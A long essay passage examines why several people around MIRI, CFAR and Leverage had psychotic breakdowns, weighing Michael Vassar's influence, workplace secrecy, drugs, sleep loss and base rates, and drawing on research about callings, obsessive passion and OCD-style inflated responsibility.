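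Some of the people who had been ill also disagreed with Alexander. Zack Davis, who had a psychotic break in February 2017, wrote that Vassar "had nothing to do with causing" it. Vassar had sometimes recommended cannabis or psilocybin to him, but he had always refused. Another person mainly blamed her own casual drug use, and said that even Vassar had told her off for it. The man who went to jail wrote that Vassar was central to his delusions, and that he had called Vassar both God and the Devil many times in his notebook. But he had spoken with Vassar very little, and he listed many other causes, including extreme physical and mental stress.

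People can be wrong about why they became ill, and Vassar's friends had a reason to defend him. But they knew better than Alexander whether Vassar had pressured them to take drugs.

The evidence on treatment is mixed. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, friends looked after Taylor at home for about a week and then, in communication with Vassar, decided that she needed a psychiatric hospital. During that week Vassar talked to her for less than an hour and suggested a medication to help her sleep, which made her psychosis worse. Taylor thought he might have predicted this with more thought, but that the suggestion was a reasonable guess. On 9 October 2017 Vassar wrote to Davis to ask how similar Taylor's breakdown was to Davis's own, adding, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message suggests that Vassar didn't count breakdowns as successes, but also that he thought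 there were too many.

A commenter on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* remembered many people in Vassar's circle bringing up, seemingly out of nowhere, how bad involuntary commitment is. By the time one of them became psychotic, the commenter wrote, that person already distrusted psychiatry and anyone who might turn to it for help. Such talk can discourage people from getting treatment even if nobody tells a sick person to avoid doctors.

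#### Selection or influence

Davis suggested that people who knew Vassar had more breakdowns because of whom Vassar chose to talk to. Vassar had once told Davis that he looked for people high in psychoticism, a personality trait that the psychologist Hans Eysenck linked to nonconformity and impulsiveness as well as to psychosis. If he did, his acquaintances would have had more breakdowns than average even if talking to him was harmless.

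One commenter thought that seeking out such people sounded deliberate. Davis replied that anybody with unusual ideas looks for a receptive audience, and that Yudkowsky's admirers had spent $28,000 on giving his Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics contests. Another commenter pointed out that mathematical talent helps people judge an argument, whereas psychoticism may only make them more likely to accept it. That seems right, and it also means that Vassar's preference for talking to such people doesn't clear him of blame, since upsetting ideas may do them more harm.

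Taylor objected that many rationalists had mocked Leverage for believing its members could pass harmful "objects" from mind to mind, but were now saying that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, or even by talking to somebody who then talked to them. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward", but said that anyone who believes in cults or emotionally abusive relationships has to accept some influence of this kind.

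A commenter who had met Vassar thought the harm came from his arguments and required no strange powers. According to the commenter, many rationalists and effective altruists think of themselves as good people because they work on AI alignment or give to the right charities, and Vassar argues persuasively that MIRI and much of effective altruism don't do what they say they do. Someone he convinces may conclude, "I'm an evil person", a phrase the commenter had read in several accounts of breakdowns.

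This is the most plausible account in the thread of Vassar's influence, although nobody has tested it. If it is right, the community is partly responsible, because criticism of an employer is much more dangerous to someone whose whole sense of moral worth depends on the job.

#### The accusations of 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong user called plex reopened the dispute with a post titled *Evil is bad actually*. Plex accuses Vassar and an associate of putting psychological pressure on people who might speak against them, until those people discredit themselves by sounding insane. Plex blames this pressure for at least one suicide and several psychoses, including one plex had many years earlier. The allegations are unproven, and most concern people the post doesn't name.

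In the comments on *Evil is bad actually*, one person asked why plex relied on vague references to other people's dealings with Vassar instead of describing plex's own in detail. Another replied that bad experiences reported by five people show a pattern, while five reported by one person might show only that this person and Vassar don't get along. That is true if the reports are independent, but people in a small community hear one another's stories, and by 2026 anyone who broke down after meeting Vassar could readily attribute it to him.

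One commenter who had met Vassar at a party in 2025 found him neither insightful nor manipulative. Another had lived with his associate for a few months and found the experience "somewhat mentally destabilizing", but said that it hadn't helped when people built her up as a dangerous cult leader. This commenter explained that even a person's silly jokes can lodge in your head if they have a supposed "reality distortion field". A team member at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, said that Lightcone had not invited Vassar to its own events for years, probably since 2021. Groups that rent its venue can still decide whom to admit.

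### When the worst outcome is part of the job

Taylor gives her own explanation in *Occupational Infohazards*, writing that MIRI had "coerced" her into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely to do immense damage by default. While psychotic, she believed she might have started a third world war and was creating hell. She considered these delusions a natural extension of what she had been thinking about at work.

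Some of MIRI's strategic thinking concerned outcomes worse than extinction. Soares talked about "hellscapes" in which an almost correctly aligned AI could keep conscious beings alive in conditions they would hate. Yudkowsky had written about an AI whose goals are the exact reverse of humanity's, which could happen if someone builds in a description of human values but gets a sign wrong, and he recommended safeguards. MIRI expected Taylor to think about AI strategy, so she concluded that thinking about extreme torture by AI "was part of my job". She added that this didn't make a breakdown inevitable, and that she didn't think it was wrong to discuss these possibilities.

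A reader on LessWrong doubted that MIRI had asked this of Taylor, and asked whether anyone there had said it was necessary or helpful to imagine such suffering in graphic detail. Taylor said no one had. She said no one had told her to imagine herself as the person who creates the worst possible AI either, though she thought the research implied it. Her claim is therefore about the subject matter and the atmosphere at MIRI, and she inferred the duty herself. A conscientious employee might well infer such a duty, and her manager might not know that she had.

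Soares, who was Taylor's manager, challenged another part of her account. Taylor recalled him saying that the pieces for building human-level AI were probably already out there, and that someone only had to put them together. She said he wouldn't tell her how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out and said she was capable of it. She called this "a completely ridiculous expectation". Soares replied that he hadn't meant to say the pieces probably existed, and hadn't believed that either of them would come up with a working design. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time. If she took him at his word, she had reason to believe her private thoughts could become as dangerous as a weapon.

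She thought the secrecy around frightening ideas was worse than the ideas themselves. She wrote that she mostly couldn't talk about them, and that the reasons for the secrecy were often secret too. Her best example of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health was that they referred her to Salamon to learn to cope with keeping secrets. She didn't go, because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests first.

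Another critic on LessWrong doubted that even 5% of people who have heard of an AI hellscape come to fear that they will create one. That is probably true, but a real cause may affect only a few of the people exposed to it, just as most smokers never get lung cancer. If the figure is right, the ideas weren't enough on their own, as Taylor had already said.

The content of a delusion doesn't reveal its cause. Taylor rightly rejects the conclusion that Vassar caused the psychosis of someone whose notebook called him the Devil, and her own delusions are equally weak evidence against MIRI. The timing is also inconclusive. She left MIRI in June 2017 and became psychotic three or four months later, which is late for a reaction to daily pressure at work, but beliefs she took with her could still have contributed.

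Taylor's current guess, which she calls highly uncertain, is that Soares and Yudkowsky each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar did. She also thinks that assigning shares of the cause to individuals makes only limited sense. Her full list of influences has more than twenty names, including several close friends, Alexander, Carl Jung and Jesus Christ. The list doesn't show which of them were necessary for the psychosis to occur.

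Her only evidence beyond her own case was that she had heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without having talked much to Vassar or Ziz. If this is right, Alexander's explanation doesn't account for some of the cases closest to MIRI. But she gave no details that would let anyone check, and the two may still have had drugs, family history or bad luck in common with the others who had breakdowns.

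### Psychedelics and three nights without sleep

The immediate triggers in Taylor's case are clearer. In September 2017 she took a psychedelic in Berkeley and lost a night's sleep. She went to a family gathering the next day, partly to overcome what she saw as a neurotic focus on risks, and again didn't sleep. After a third sleepless night, she began to hallucinate and got lost walking around town. Her friends then watched her to see whether she slept, and her anxiety about this made sleeping harder.

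Psychedelics and severe sleep loss can each bring on psychotic symptoms, and she had both within a few days. Sleeplessness can also be an early symptom of psychosis, so the illness may have caused some of her sleep loss. Still, a psychiatrist could explain this sequence without knowing anything about AI or Vassar.

Taylor had started taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly because a friend who sometimes taught at CFAR events told her something like CFAR couldn't legally recommend a certain drug, "but...". She no longer remembers how the sentence ended. The remark shows that somebody near CFAR was encouraging drug use, but it is weak evidence about CFAR's own staff, several of whom remembered the opposite.

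Drugs were involved in many of the other cases too. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, Anna Salamon listed the 11 full manic or psychotic episodes she could easily recall in the wider Bay Area rationalist community. She knew that a psychedelic or cannabis had preceded five and that neither had preceded three, and she was unsure about the other three. One of the people she was unsure about had spent several weeks on an experimental sleep schedule during an internship at Leverage, and she thought the schedule had helped set off the episode. On her count, drugs or drastic sleep loss came before between six and eight of the 11 episodes.

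She listed the cases from memory and said she had probably forgotten some. Her list is still the most useful evidence on causes, because she had spent more than 200 hours dealing with psychosis in the community and did not pick the cases to support one theory. Three to five of the episodes on it had no obvious physical trigger. The man who went to jail may be one of these, since two commenters on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* looked for evidence that he had taken drugs and found none.

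Blaming the breakdowns on drugs also doesn't explain why people took the drugs. Taylor took them to improve her mind, and many people around her saw that kind of self-improvement as part of saving the world. A student who takes the same drug at a party also runs a risk, but probably won't treat a frightening thought as an important discovery.

### The people who came

The community may have attracted people who were already at higher risk. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) puts some of the blame on the community's marketing. Yudkowsky's essays implied that readers who learned to think better could solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Several interviewees said the essays supplied the raw material for a cult, though the article notes that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running one.

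Salamon made a similar point in the 2025 discussion. She thought Yudkowsky's essays and novel had told readers that hardly anything except this work was meaningful, and that nobody felt responsible for many of the people who came to Berkeley. In her recollection, many of the worst episodes happened at the edges of the community, in shared houses full of people without jobs. People employed by the main organizations, or by a company like Google, had colleagues and routines that kept them steadier.

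Her description counts against the idea that working at MIRI was the usual cause, because most of the people she had in mind never worked there. As a former head of CFAR, she had a reason to prefer this conclusion, and she hadn't been in close touch with the community since early 2020. Her description also doesn't fit Taylor very well, since Taylor had a good degree and a respected job until a few months before her breakdown, and friends noticed within days when she fell ill.

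Prior vulnerability probably played some part. Taylor has written that an online self-test suggests she is mildly schizotypal, meaning she has some traits of schizophrenia without the illness. People with unusual minds may also be more willing to move across the country because they were persuaded by an argument about AI.

Adele Lopez, who has studied cases in which chatbots seemed to draw people into psychosis, told Salamon that the community was using vulnerability as an excuse for doing nothing. She argued that even vulnerable people don't break down at random, and that rationalist ideas often seemed to be involved in triggering the episodes. She compared the community to an aikido school whose students keep tearing knee ligaments, where the instructor could blame the students' weak knees or find out which exercises are hurting them. Lopez suspected that sudden changes in how people see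 themselves were especially dangerous, above all when others pushed for them. Salamon found this plausible and described her own similar ideas as a hobbyist's speculation.

### The group around Ziz

The group around Ziz is the clearest example of isolation in a splinter group. Ziz, a blogger, had been part of the community around CFAR but came to regard it as corrupt. Taylor writes that people who broke away with Ziz tended to be highly scrupulous, and that the group did nothing to soften the effects. Two people associated with it died by suicide. Alexander considered it an offshoot of Vassar's circle, though he expected both groups to deny that.

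The group's morality was strict. For Ziz, a "good" person tried to benefit all sentient life without favoring anyone nearby, and members were typically vegan to show that such a life was possible. They also believed that each half of the brain contained a separate person and that one could be good and the other selfish, so a member could suspect half of their own mind of being an enemy.

Ziz had also worried about doing more harm than good. According to a LessWrong commenter's summary of Ziz's own account, Ziz asked Salamon whether Ziz's effect on AI safety was likely to be negative, and Salamon said yes. That answer would be hard to hear in any job, and much harder for someone who thinks the fate of all sentient life is at stake.

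In 2019 Ziz LaSota and a few others held a masked protest at a CFAR event and handed out pamphlets. Venue staff called the police, who arrested the protesters. Investigators have linked people from the group to six deaths between 2022 and January 2025, including those of a California landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Two of the six dead belonged to the group. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025 on trespassing and weapons charges. In August 2025 federal prosecutors said they would seek the death penalty against the person charged with murdering the agent. The defendant pleaded not guilty. At the end of 2025 no jury had reached a verdict in any of the killings, and prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of them.

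The group was tiny, and the violence began five years after the psychoses of 2017, so it is weak evidence about why a MIRI researcher might fall ill. It does show that a few people can go as far as violence once they distrust everyone outside their group who might tell them to stop.

### How many cases should we expect?

Some people in any large group will become psychotic, whatever the group believes. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year. The expected number of new cases in a group is this rate multiplied by the number of people and the number of years.

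Suppose that MIRI, CFAR and their close friends numbered 150 people. At a rate of 26.6 cases per 100,000 people per year, we would expect about 0.12 cases among them over the three years from 2017 to 2019 (150 × 3 × 26.6/100,000). In a wider community of 3,000, we would expect about 2.4.

These figures are probably too low, because psychosis most often begins in early adulthood and the community was young. The last column of the table doubles the rate as a rough allowance for this. The middle row uses the CFAR workshop director's guess that 500 people had worked with the organizations "in some capacity".

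| Who counts | People | Expected cases in three years | Expected at double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and close friends | 150 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Anyone who worked with MIRI or CFAR in some capacity | 500 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The wider Bay Area community | 3,000 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Taylor's first essay describes three people who had worked for MIRI, including herself. If all three were psychotic and belong among the 150, chance is a poor explanation. Chance would produce three or more cases in about 1 in 4,000 groups of that size, or 1 in 500 at the doubled rate. Adding the other two people she mentions makes five cases in the community of 3,000. Chance would produce five or more about 1 time in 10, or about half the time at the doubled rate.

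So the same breakdowns look alarming or ordinary depending on who counts as a member. Both totals are uncertain. Taylor says that the other people in her immediate circle went into psychiatric institutions, but she doesn't say that all of them were psychotic. Nobody has published a list of the 150, and if we draw the boundary after learning who fell ill, we can make almost any group look dangerous. The total of five for the larger group is probably too low, because Taylor can't have heard about everyone in it.

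Salamon's list allows a second check. She put the community at several thousand people, and her 11 cases seem to cover about ten years. At the ordinary rate, a community of 3,000 would have eight cases in ten years on average, and chance alone would produce 11 or more nearly one time in five. A community of 5,000 would average 13, more than she counted. Her list leaves out episodes she had forgotten or never heard of, but it also includes mania, which the published rate covers only when the person is also psychotic.

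The wider community may therefore have had no more psychosis than other groups of young adults. An excess among people close to MIRI is more likely, but the evidence is three cases, two of which are known only from Taylor's account. A better count would require people to report their own episodes, and they have good reasons not to. One participant in the 2025 discussion knew people who still struggled to get jobs or grants because of a single episode years earlier.

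## Did believing they could save the world make people work better?

The belief that a few people might save the world brought talent to a problem that almost nobody else was working on. In 2008 a gifted mathematician had no career reason to think about AI risk, since universities had no posts in it and companies had no related products to sell. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, started MIRI without waiting for institutional approval. When the big AI companies later wanted safety researchers, they hired some from this small circle. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote a paper with MIRI's staff in 2015 and went on to lead a safety team at OpenAI.

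A commenter on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* argued that intense communities can produce innovations that wouldn't otherwise happen, because they concentrate on things the rest of society neglects. This can be true even if their members overrate themselves. Someone who thinks their chance of success is one in ten, when it is really one in ten thousand, may do useful work that a more realistic person wouldn't have attempted.

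Warnings about the dangers of AI may also do harm by attracting talented people who then help build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by getting people interested in it.

### Two theorems, and two out of ten

Jessica Taylor's work at MIRI is a good example of what an able recruit could contribute. She had considered a doctorate at Stanford or Berkeley, and had thought of many of the ideas in LessWrong's essays before she read them. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she describes the research as extending the community's conversations into rigorous mathematics, and names two results among her best.

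The first result concerns reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about what computer programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device. Taylor and two co-authors proved that such a device can exist without contradiction if it may answer at random in borderline cases. This matters for game theory, where each player has to predict others who are predicting them. In the second result, on logical induction, Taylor and four co-authors proved that a program can revise its probabilities for unproved statements so well that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

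Reflective oracles and logical induction are real mathematics that anyone with the training can check, but neither gives an engineer a way to make an actual AI safe. No computer could run a reflective oracle, and the logical induction program is far too slow to use.

It's hard to say how much the world-saving ethos contributed to them. Taylor had a Stanford degree and an offer from Google, so she would probably have done good research anywhere. MIRI paid her to think about abstract questions, with no classes to teach and no product to ship, and gave her strong collaborators. To separate these influences, we would need to compare similar researchers with the same money and freedom, only some of whom thought the world depended on them. I know of no such comparison for MIRI, CFAR or Leverage.

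The ethos explains why she was working on these questions, since Google was unlikely to pay her to study reflective oracles, but it explains less about why the proofs were good. The timing suggests that she didn't need alarm to do her best work. Both results date from 2015 and 2016, before the shorter timelines and secrecy of early 2017. But she left a few months after that, so there is little later work to compare them with. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research it had started in 2017, most of it secret, had largely failed.

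Leverage was at least as ambitious, but in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the former visitor from 2014 rated its output "like a 2/10" and called its record indefensible. The visitor also rated how "reality-distorting" organizations could be, giving Leverage about 9 and MIRI, CFAR, two other research and EA organizations and several startups 7 or below.

These scores are one critic's impressions, and Leverage published so little that an outsider could easily have missed good work. But the visitor pointed out that the new Leverage switched to completely different research after 2019, which looked like a tacit admission that the old methods hadn't worked as well as promised.

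The subject matter may explain part of the contrast, because ambition is safer in a field where other people can show that you are wrong. A mathematician who badly wants a theorem to be true still has to prove it, and colleagues can find gaps in the proof. Leverage's staff judged their methods largely by how they felt afterwards, so they could easily mistake a strong wish to succeed for success.

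### What zookeepers gain and give up

Psychologists and management researchers have studied people with a "calling", meaning people who feel meant to do their work. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers in the United States, used the interviews to form hypotheses, and tested these in a survey of keepers from 157 American and Canadian zoos.

Zookeeping is dirty, repetitive and badly paid. Yet according to Longreads, keepers told the interviewers "I knew this is what I was meant to do", and many described feeling drawn to animals from early childhood. In the survey, keepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work and identified more closely with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up pay, comfort and free time for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

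Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling tended to earn less. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggested that managers might pay such people less "because they know you won't quit". That would be exploitation. A more innocent explanation is that people without a calling may leave the worst-paid zoos, so mostly devoted keepers remain there. A survey of who earns what can't distinguish between these explanations.

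Thompson said, however, that when devoted keepers disagreed with management, they felt "moral outrage" where others might feel disappointment, and they could be hard on colleagues too. Similarly, Taylor accepted lower pay at MIRI because the mission mattered, and later judged the organization severely by the standard of that mission.

Unlike a zookeeper, who is responsible for the animals in one zoo and can see by evening that they have eaten, someone trying to prevent human extinction may work for years without learning whether any of it helped. We might therefore expect people doing this work to find it as meaningful and be as willing to make sacrifices for it, but to get less daily satisfaction from it.

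Most people with a calling seem to do well. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) combined 201 papers covering almost 186,000 people. A sense of calling correlated with finding work meaningful (0.61) and with job satisfaction (0.46), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with strain, which includes anxiety, poor sleep and exhaustion, was −0.23, so people with callings were under slightly less strain on average.

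This is good evidence against assuming that a mission harms the people who believe in it. But the results for strain varied so much that a calling could well go with more strain in some workplaces. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether a calling makes people happy or happy workers come to see their job as a calling. Surveys of current staff also miss anyone who has already broken down and left.

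Dobrow and colleagues also compared callings centered on personal passion with callings centered on duty or destiny, which are closer to world-saving. Duty-centered callings went with more meaning but less job satisfaction than passion-centered ones, although the result for meaning relied on only two studies of duty-centered callings. People with callings had stayed in their jobs barely longer than others, which doesn't fit well with Thompson's idea that managers can count on them not to quit. Job performance was not among the review's eight main outcomes, so the review provides little evidence on whether a calling makes anyone work better.

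### Extra work for the people who love it

Even if a calling is good for most people, others may take advantage of it. In a series of studies, Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020, *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*) asked people to judge the treatment of workers. Participants found it more acceptable to give someone unpaid overtime or demeaning tasks outside the job description if they thought that person was passionate about the work. They assumed that a passionate worker would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward. Participants who learned that a worker was being exploited were also more inclined to think the worker must be passionate.

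Judging a case in a study has no consequences for the participant, so this doesn't show what managers do. *Managers Allocate Additional Tasks to Intrinsically Motivated Employees* (Bae and Woolley, 2026) looked at how managers hand out work. The research included 10 experiments with more than 4,300 managers and employees. One manager, quoted by Quartz, needed somebody in her finance team to take notes at a weekly meeting and tended to pick a man with a reputation for helping out.

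Northeastern Global News' *The downside of managers relying too heavily on ‘intrinsically motivated’ workers* (2026) describes two of the studies. In the first, managers with two direct reports chose which one should get chores such as filing or planning an office party. In 55% of cases, they picked the one they thought enjoyed the job more, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Managers' tendency to give extra work to more motivated employees was stronger in the laboratory. Two "employees" competed at data entry for eight minutes, with a $5 bonus for whoever did more, while a "manager" had to pull one of them away for another task. The managers knew this would hurt that person's chances, and 74% chose the more motivated employee. Only about 30% of the more motivated employees won the bonus, compared with the 50% expected in an even contest. Managers in the research also expected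 extra work to lower such employees' job satisfaction by 0.2 points, but the employees reported a drop of a full point. Bae thought most managers meant no harm and were turning to the person they could rely on.

Colleagues can add to the pressure. One of the researchers behind a 2023 survey of more than 1,200 employees writes in *Why Treating Love For Work Like A Moral Virtue Can Backfire* (Religion Unplugged, 2025) that employees who thought it virtuous to work for enjoyment tended to expect the same of everyone else and to look down on working for pay or recognition. Among such colleagues, someone who asks for a raise may seem to care less about the cause.

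A rationalist commenter in *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* warned that newcomers willing to donate, work for a better world and take strange ideas seriously were easy targets for anybody who wanted free labor. The commenter imagined a founder asking someone to build an app for free in return for a vague promise to give to charity. None of this shows that managers at MIRI or CFAR exploited anyone, and many of them had made the same sacrifices. But managers who give up their own evenings for the mission may find it harder to see that their employees should keep theirs.

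### Wanting the outcome and needing it

Two researchers might look equally dedicated even though one wants the world to survive and the other needs to be the person who saves it. If a rival laboratory found a way to make advanced AI safe, the first would be delighted, while the second might feel both relieved and worthless.

Crocker and Park (2011), in *Contingencies of Self-Worth*, argue that the level of people's self-esteem matters less than what they think they must be or do to have worth. Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues (2003), in *Les Passions de l’Âme*, make a related distinction between obsessive and harmonious passion. A passion is obsessive when people feel an internal pressure to pursue an activity they love, often because they tie acceptance or self-worth to it. It is harmonious when they choose the activity freely and it fits with the rest of their lives.

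*The psychology of passion* (Curran, Hill and colleagues, 2015) combined 94 studies of both kinds of passion in work, education, sport and leisure. The table gives some of the resulting correlations.

| Outcome | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Dwelling on the activity (rumination) | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Conflict with the rest of life | −0.16 | 0.32 |
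| Objective performance | 0.10 | 0.09 |

People with a more obsessive passion put in more hours and had more trouble leaving the activity alone, but they performed no better by objective measures such as grades and game scores. Only six studies measured objective performance, and their estimate for obsessive passion is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Still, these results give little support to the idea that excellent work requires self-imposed pressure.

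The two kinds of passion are also associated with different kinds of persistence. *Psychometric properties and measurement invariance of the Rigid and Flexible Persistence Scale* (Peixoto, Silva and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of 512 workers in which obsessive passion predicted rigid persistence, which the questionnaire measures with statements such as "I am willing to do anything to reach the top at work". Harmonious passion mainly predicted flexible persistence, such as working hard for a goal but being able to stop if necessary. Peixoto's team found a similar pattern among 400 Brazilian workers.

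In the earlier study, rigid and flexible persistence were both associated with good results at work, but only flexible persistence was associated with well-being outside it. Harry's "no matter what" sounds rigid, though he is talking about protecting other people and the questionnaire is about getting to the top. LRCS's *Passion for A Cause*, a summary from Vallerand's laboratory, concludes that obsessive passion for a cause may help the cause to some extent but also hurt it by encouraging extreme behavior.

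According to *Mental Recovery and Running-Related Injuries in Recreational Runners*, the theory also predicts that people with a harmonious passion will cut back or stop when conditions become harmful, because they remain in control of the activity. A runner with an injured knee can rest it for a month, but they lose much more by doing so if running is what makes them feel worthwhile.

Honesty about failure is harder to study, but people whose self-worth depends on success have more to lose by admitting they failed. Crocker and Park (2004), in *The Costly Pursuit of Self-Esteem*, argue that such people try to prove their abilities and react to threats in ways that hinder learning. An experiment in *From vulnerability to resilience* (2004) tested part of this. Among people whose self-worth depended on academic success, those the researchers primed to think of intelligence as fixed felt worse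 about themselves after failing a test than after passing one. Priming people to think that intelligence can grow removed the effect. The experiment measured feelings, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people hide their failures.

Heroic responsibility can encourage people either to abandon a failing plan or to cling to it. Yudkowsky's essays tell readers to aim at the result and keep in mind every reason to expect failure. Someone who follows that advice has no reason to defend a plan that isn't working, and in 2020 MIRI publicly admitted that its own plan wasn't. But Harry also tells Hermione that whatever happens is always her fault. If she believes him, she can't give up on a plan without admitting guilt, and she remains responsible even if she hands the job to someone better.

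## How can a sense of responsibility become scrupulosity?

Psychologists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often see people who can't stop feeling responsible for something. OCD consists of obsessions, which are recurring unwanted thoughts, and compulsions, which are things a person feels driven to do in response. The International OCD Foundation's guide *What is OCD & Scrupulosity?* describes scrupulosity as OCD in which the obsessions are religious or moral.

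### The cycle

In *Obsessional-compulsive problems*, the clinical psychologist Paul Salkovskis (1985) proposed that the problem is how people interpret their unwanted thoughts, not the thoughts themselves. Almost everyone has such thoughts. A parent cuddling a baby may suddenly imagine killing it. Most parents shudder and forget about it, but one may decide that the thought reveals a real danger and that they must make sure nothing happens.

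In *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder* (1999), Salkovskis describes the belief at work here: the person thinks they have decisive power to cause or prevent something that they feel must not happen. The feared outcome may be a death or a fire, or it may be purely moral, such as having become wicked. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. An unwanted thought or doubt occurs.
2. The person takes it to mean that they could cause harm, or could prevent it.
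3. They become anxious and start watching for similar thoughts.
4. They check, ask for reassurance, avoid the situation or try to push the thought away.
5. They feel better, and give the checking credit for keeping everyone safe. The belief survives, and the thought returns more easily.

A 1976 experiment, which Salkovskis describes, shows why the fifth step matters. Researchers put 12 compulsive checkers in situations that gave them the urge to check. When the participants checked, their anxiety fell at once. When the researchers asked them not to check, it fell by a similar amount within an hour. Someone who always checks has no chance to learn that the anxiety would have passed anyway.

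Heroic responsibility asks people to notice possible harms and deliberately treat them as their responsibility. That needn't lead to a compulsion, because a person can do something useful about a harm and then stop. But Salkovskis thinks obsessional problems arise when sensitive people try too hard to be certain that they haven't caused harm, and Harry's rule that trying your best is no excuse removes the usual reason to stop.

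Even so, some anxious people find the idea helpful. In the 2014 LessWrong discussion about nursing, one commenter with an anxious streak wrote that Hermione's approach would have been worse for them, because they would have kept expecting institutions to work and kept being disappointed. The commenter had also learned to see taking on too much responsibility as irresponsible, a qualification Harry doesn't offer.

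### Tests of the model

People with OCD hold stronger beliefs about responsibility than other people. *The Specificity of Inflated Responsibility Beliefs to OCD* (Pozza and Dettore, 2014) combined 22 studies with 8,541 participants. Patients with OCD scored 1.13 standard deviations above healthy people, which puts the average patient above roughly 87% of them. The gap between OCD patients and patients with anxiety disorders was smaller, at 0.66 standard deviations, and studies that found no gap may have gone unpublished. These beliefs aren't unique to OCD, since *Obsessive Beliefs in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* also links them to social anxiety, eating disorders and generalized anxiety.

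These studies measured beliefs and symptoms at the same time, so they can't show which came first. The questionnaires are also harder to interpret for effective altruists, because a high score could reflect a considered moral view. Researchers measure inflated responsibility partly by whether people agree that they are to blame for the consequences if they foresee danger and don't act. Many moral philosophers would agree with that, and so would many calm and cheerful people who give money to malaria charities.

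Experiments give better evidence about cause. Arntz, Voncken and Goosen (2007), in *Responsibility and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, gave a sorting task to OCD patients, patients with other anxiety problems, and people with neither, and gave some participants in each group much more responsibility for the result than others. The OCD patients with high responsibility checked more, and reported more OCD-like experiences, than every other group. Extra responsibility evidently affected people with OCD more than the other participants.

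A later experiment by Adam Radomsky and colleagues did not find this effect. The National Elf Service, a website about mental health research, reviewed it in 2022. Thirty people with OCD and 30 students checked stove burners and lamps in a laboratory kitchen. Half signed a contract accepting full responsibility for any damage and checked alone. The other half had a researcher in the room who took the responsibility. Being responsible made no overall difference to how long participants checked. People with OCD and students both spent longer on the stove, which could start a fire, than on the lamps, which could only waste electricity, and the difference was larger among those with OCD. The study was small, and the reviewer, a colleague of Radomsky's, suspected that the contract hadn't worked as intended. Still, the prediction failed, and the result suggests that the severity of the feared harm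 may matter at least as much as who is responsible for preventing it.

Vos, Huibers and Arntz (2012), in *Experimental investigation of targeting responsibility versus danger in cognitive therapy*, randomly assigned 40 patients to therapy aimed at their beliefs about responsibility and 38 to therapy aimed at their exaggerated sense of danger. Both groups improved substantially, with no difference between them. If inflated responsibility were the main reason these patients stayed ill, we would expect the first therapy to do better, though a trial of 78 people could miss a modest advantage.

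The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what triggers the obsession and resist the compulsion. Reid, Laws and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive behavioural therapy with exposure and response prevention*, combined 36 trials with 2,020 patients in total and found a large average benefit of 0.74 standard deviations over the comparison groups. But the treatment did no better than other active psychological therapies. The benefit was 0.95 in the 28 trials whose researchers seemed to favor the treatment beforehand, and 0.02 in the other eight. Some of that gap may come from what each trial compared the treatment with. Even so, the trials are much stronger evidence that people with OCD can improve than they are for Salkovskis's explanation of why they became ill.

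I would therefore treat inflated responsibility as one of several beliefs that can keep the cycle going.

### A forecast that never comes out

Suppose an AI researcher named Nadia has drafted a blog post estimating when AI will match human abilities. While proofreading, she wonders whether the post might make some laboratory hurry. Many forecasters have probably had this thought and considered it only briefly. Nadia takes it as a warning. She reasons that because she has foreseen the harm, it will be her fault if she publishes and it happens.

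A writer rereads the draft of her post looking for dangerous sentences and deletes a graph. She asks a friend whether the rest is all right, and the friend says yes. That evening she worries that the friend may have skimmed it, so she asks again. After two weeks of this she puts the post away and feels enormous relief. No disaster follows, and she never learns that publishing would have been just as uneventful. The next time, she becomes anxious sooner, perhaps over some private notes. Eventually she may become anxious whenever she thinks about the subject.

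Nadia's friend could tell her that the danger is tiny. Suppose Nadia puts the chance that her post causes human extinction at one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If the friend persuades her that the chance is one in a billion, that still leaves eight expected deaths. Nobody can estimate the effects of a blog post precisely enough to convince her that the chance is zero.

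Salkovskis noticed the same thing in patients who weren't doing calculations. A catastrophe that seems quite unlikely but especially awful still distresses them greatly, and they try hard to prevent it, even if they appear to regard the fear as senseless. He advises therapists not to argue about probabilities early in treatment.

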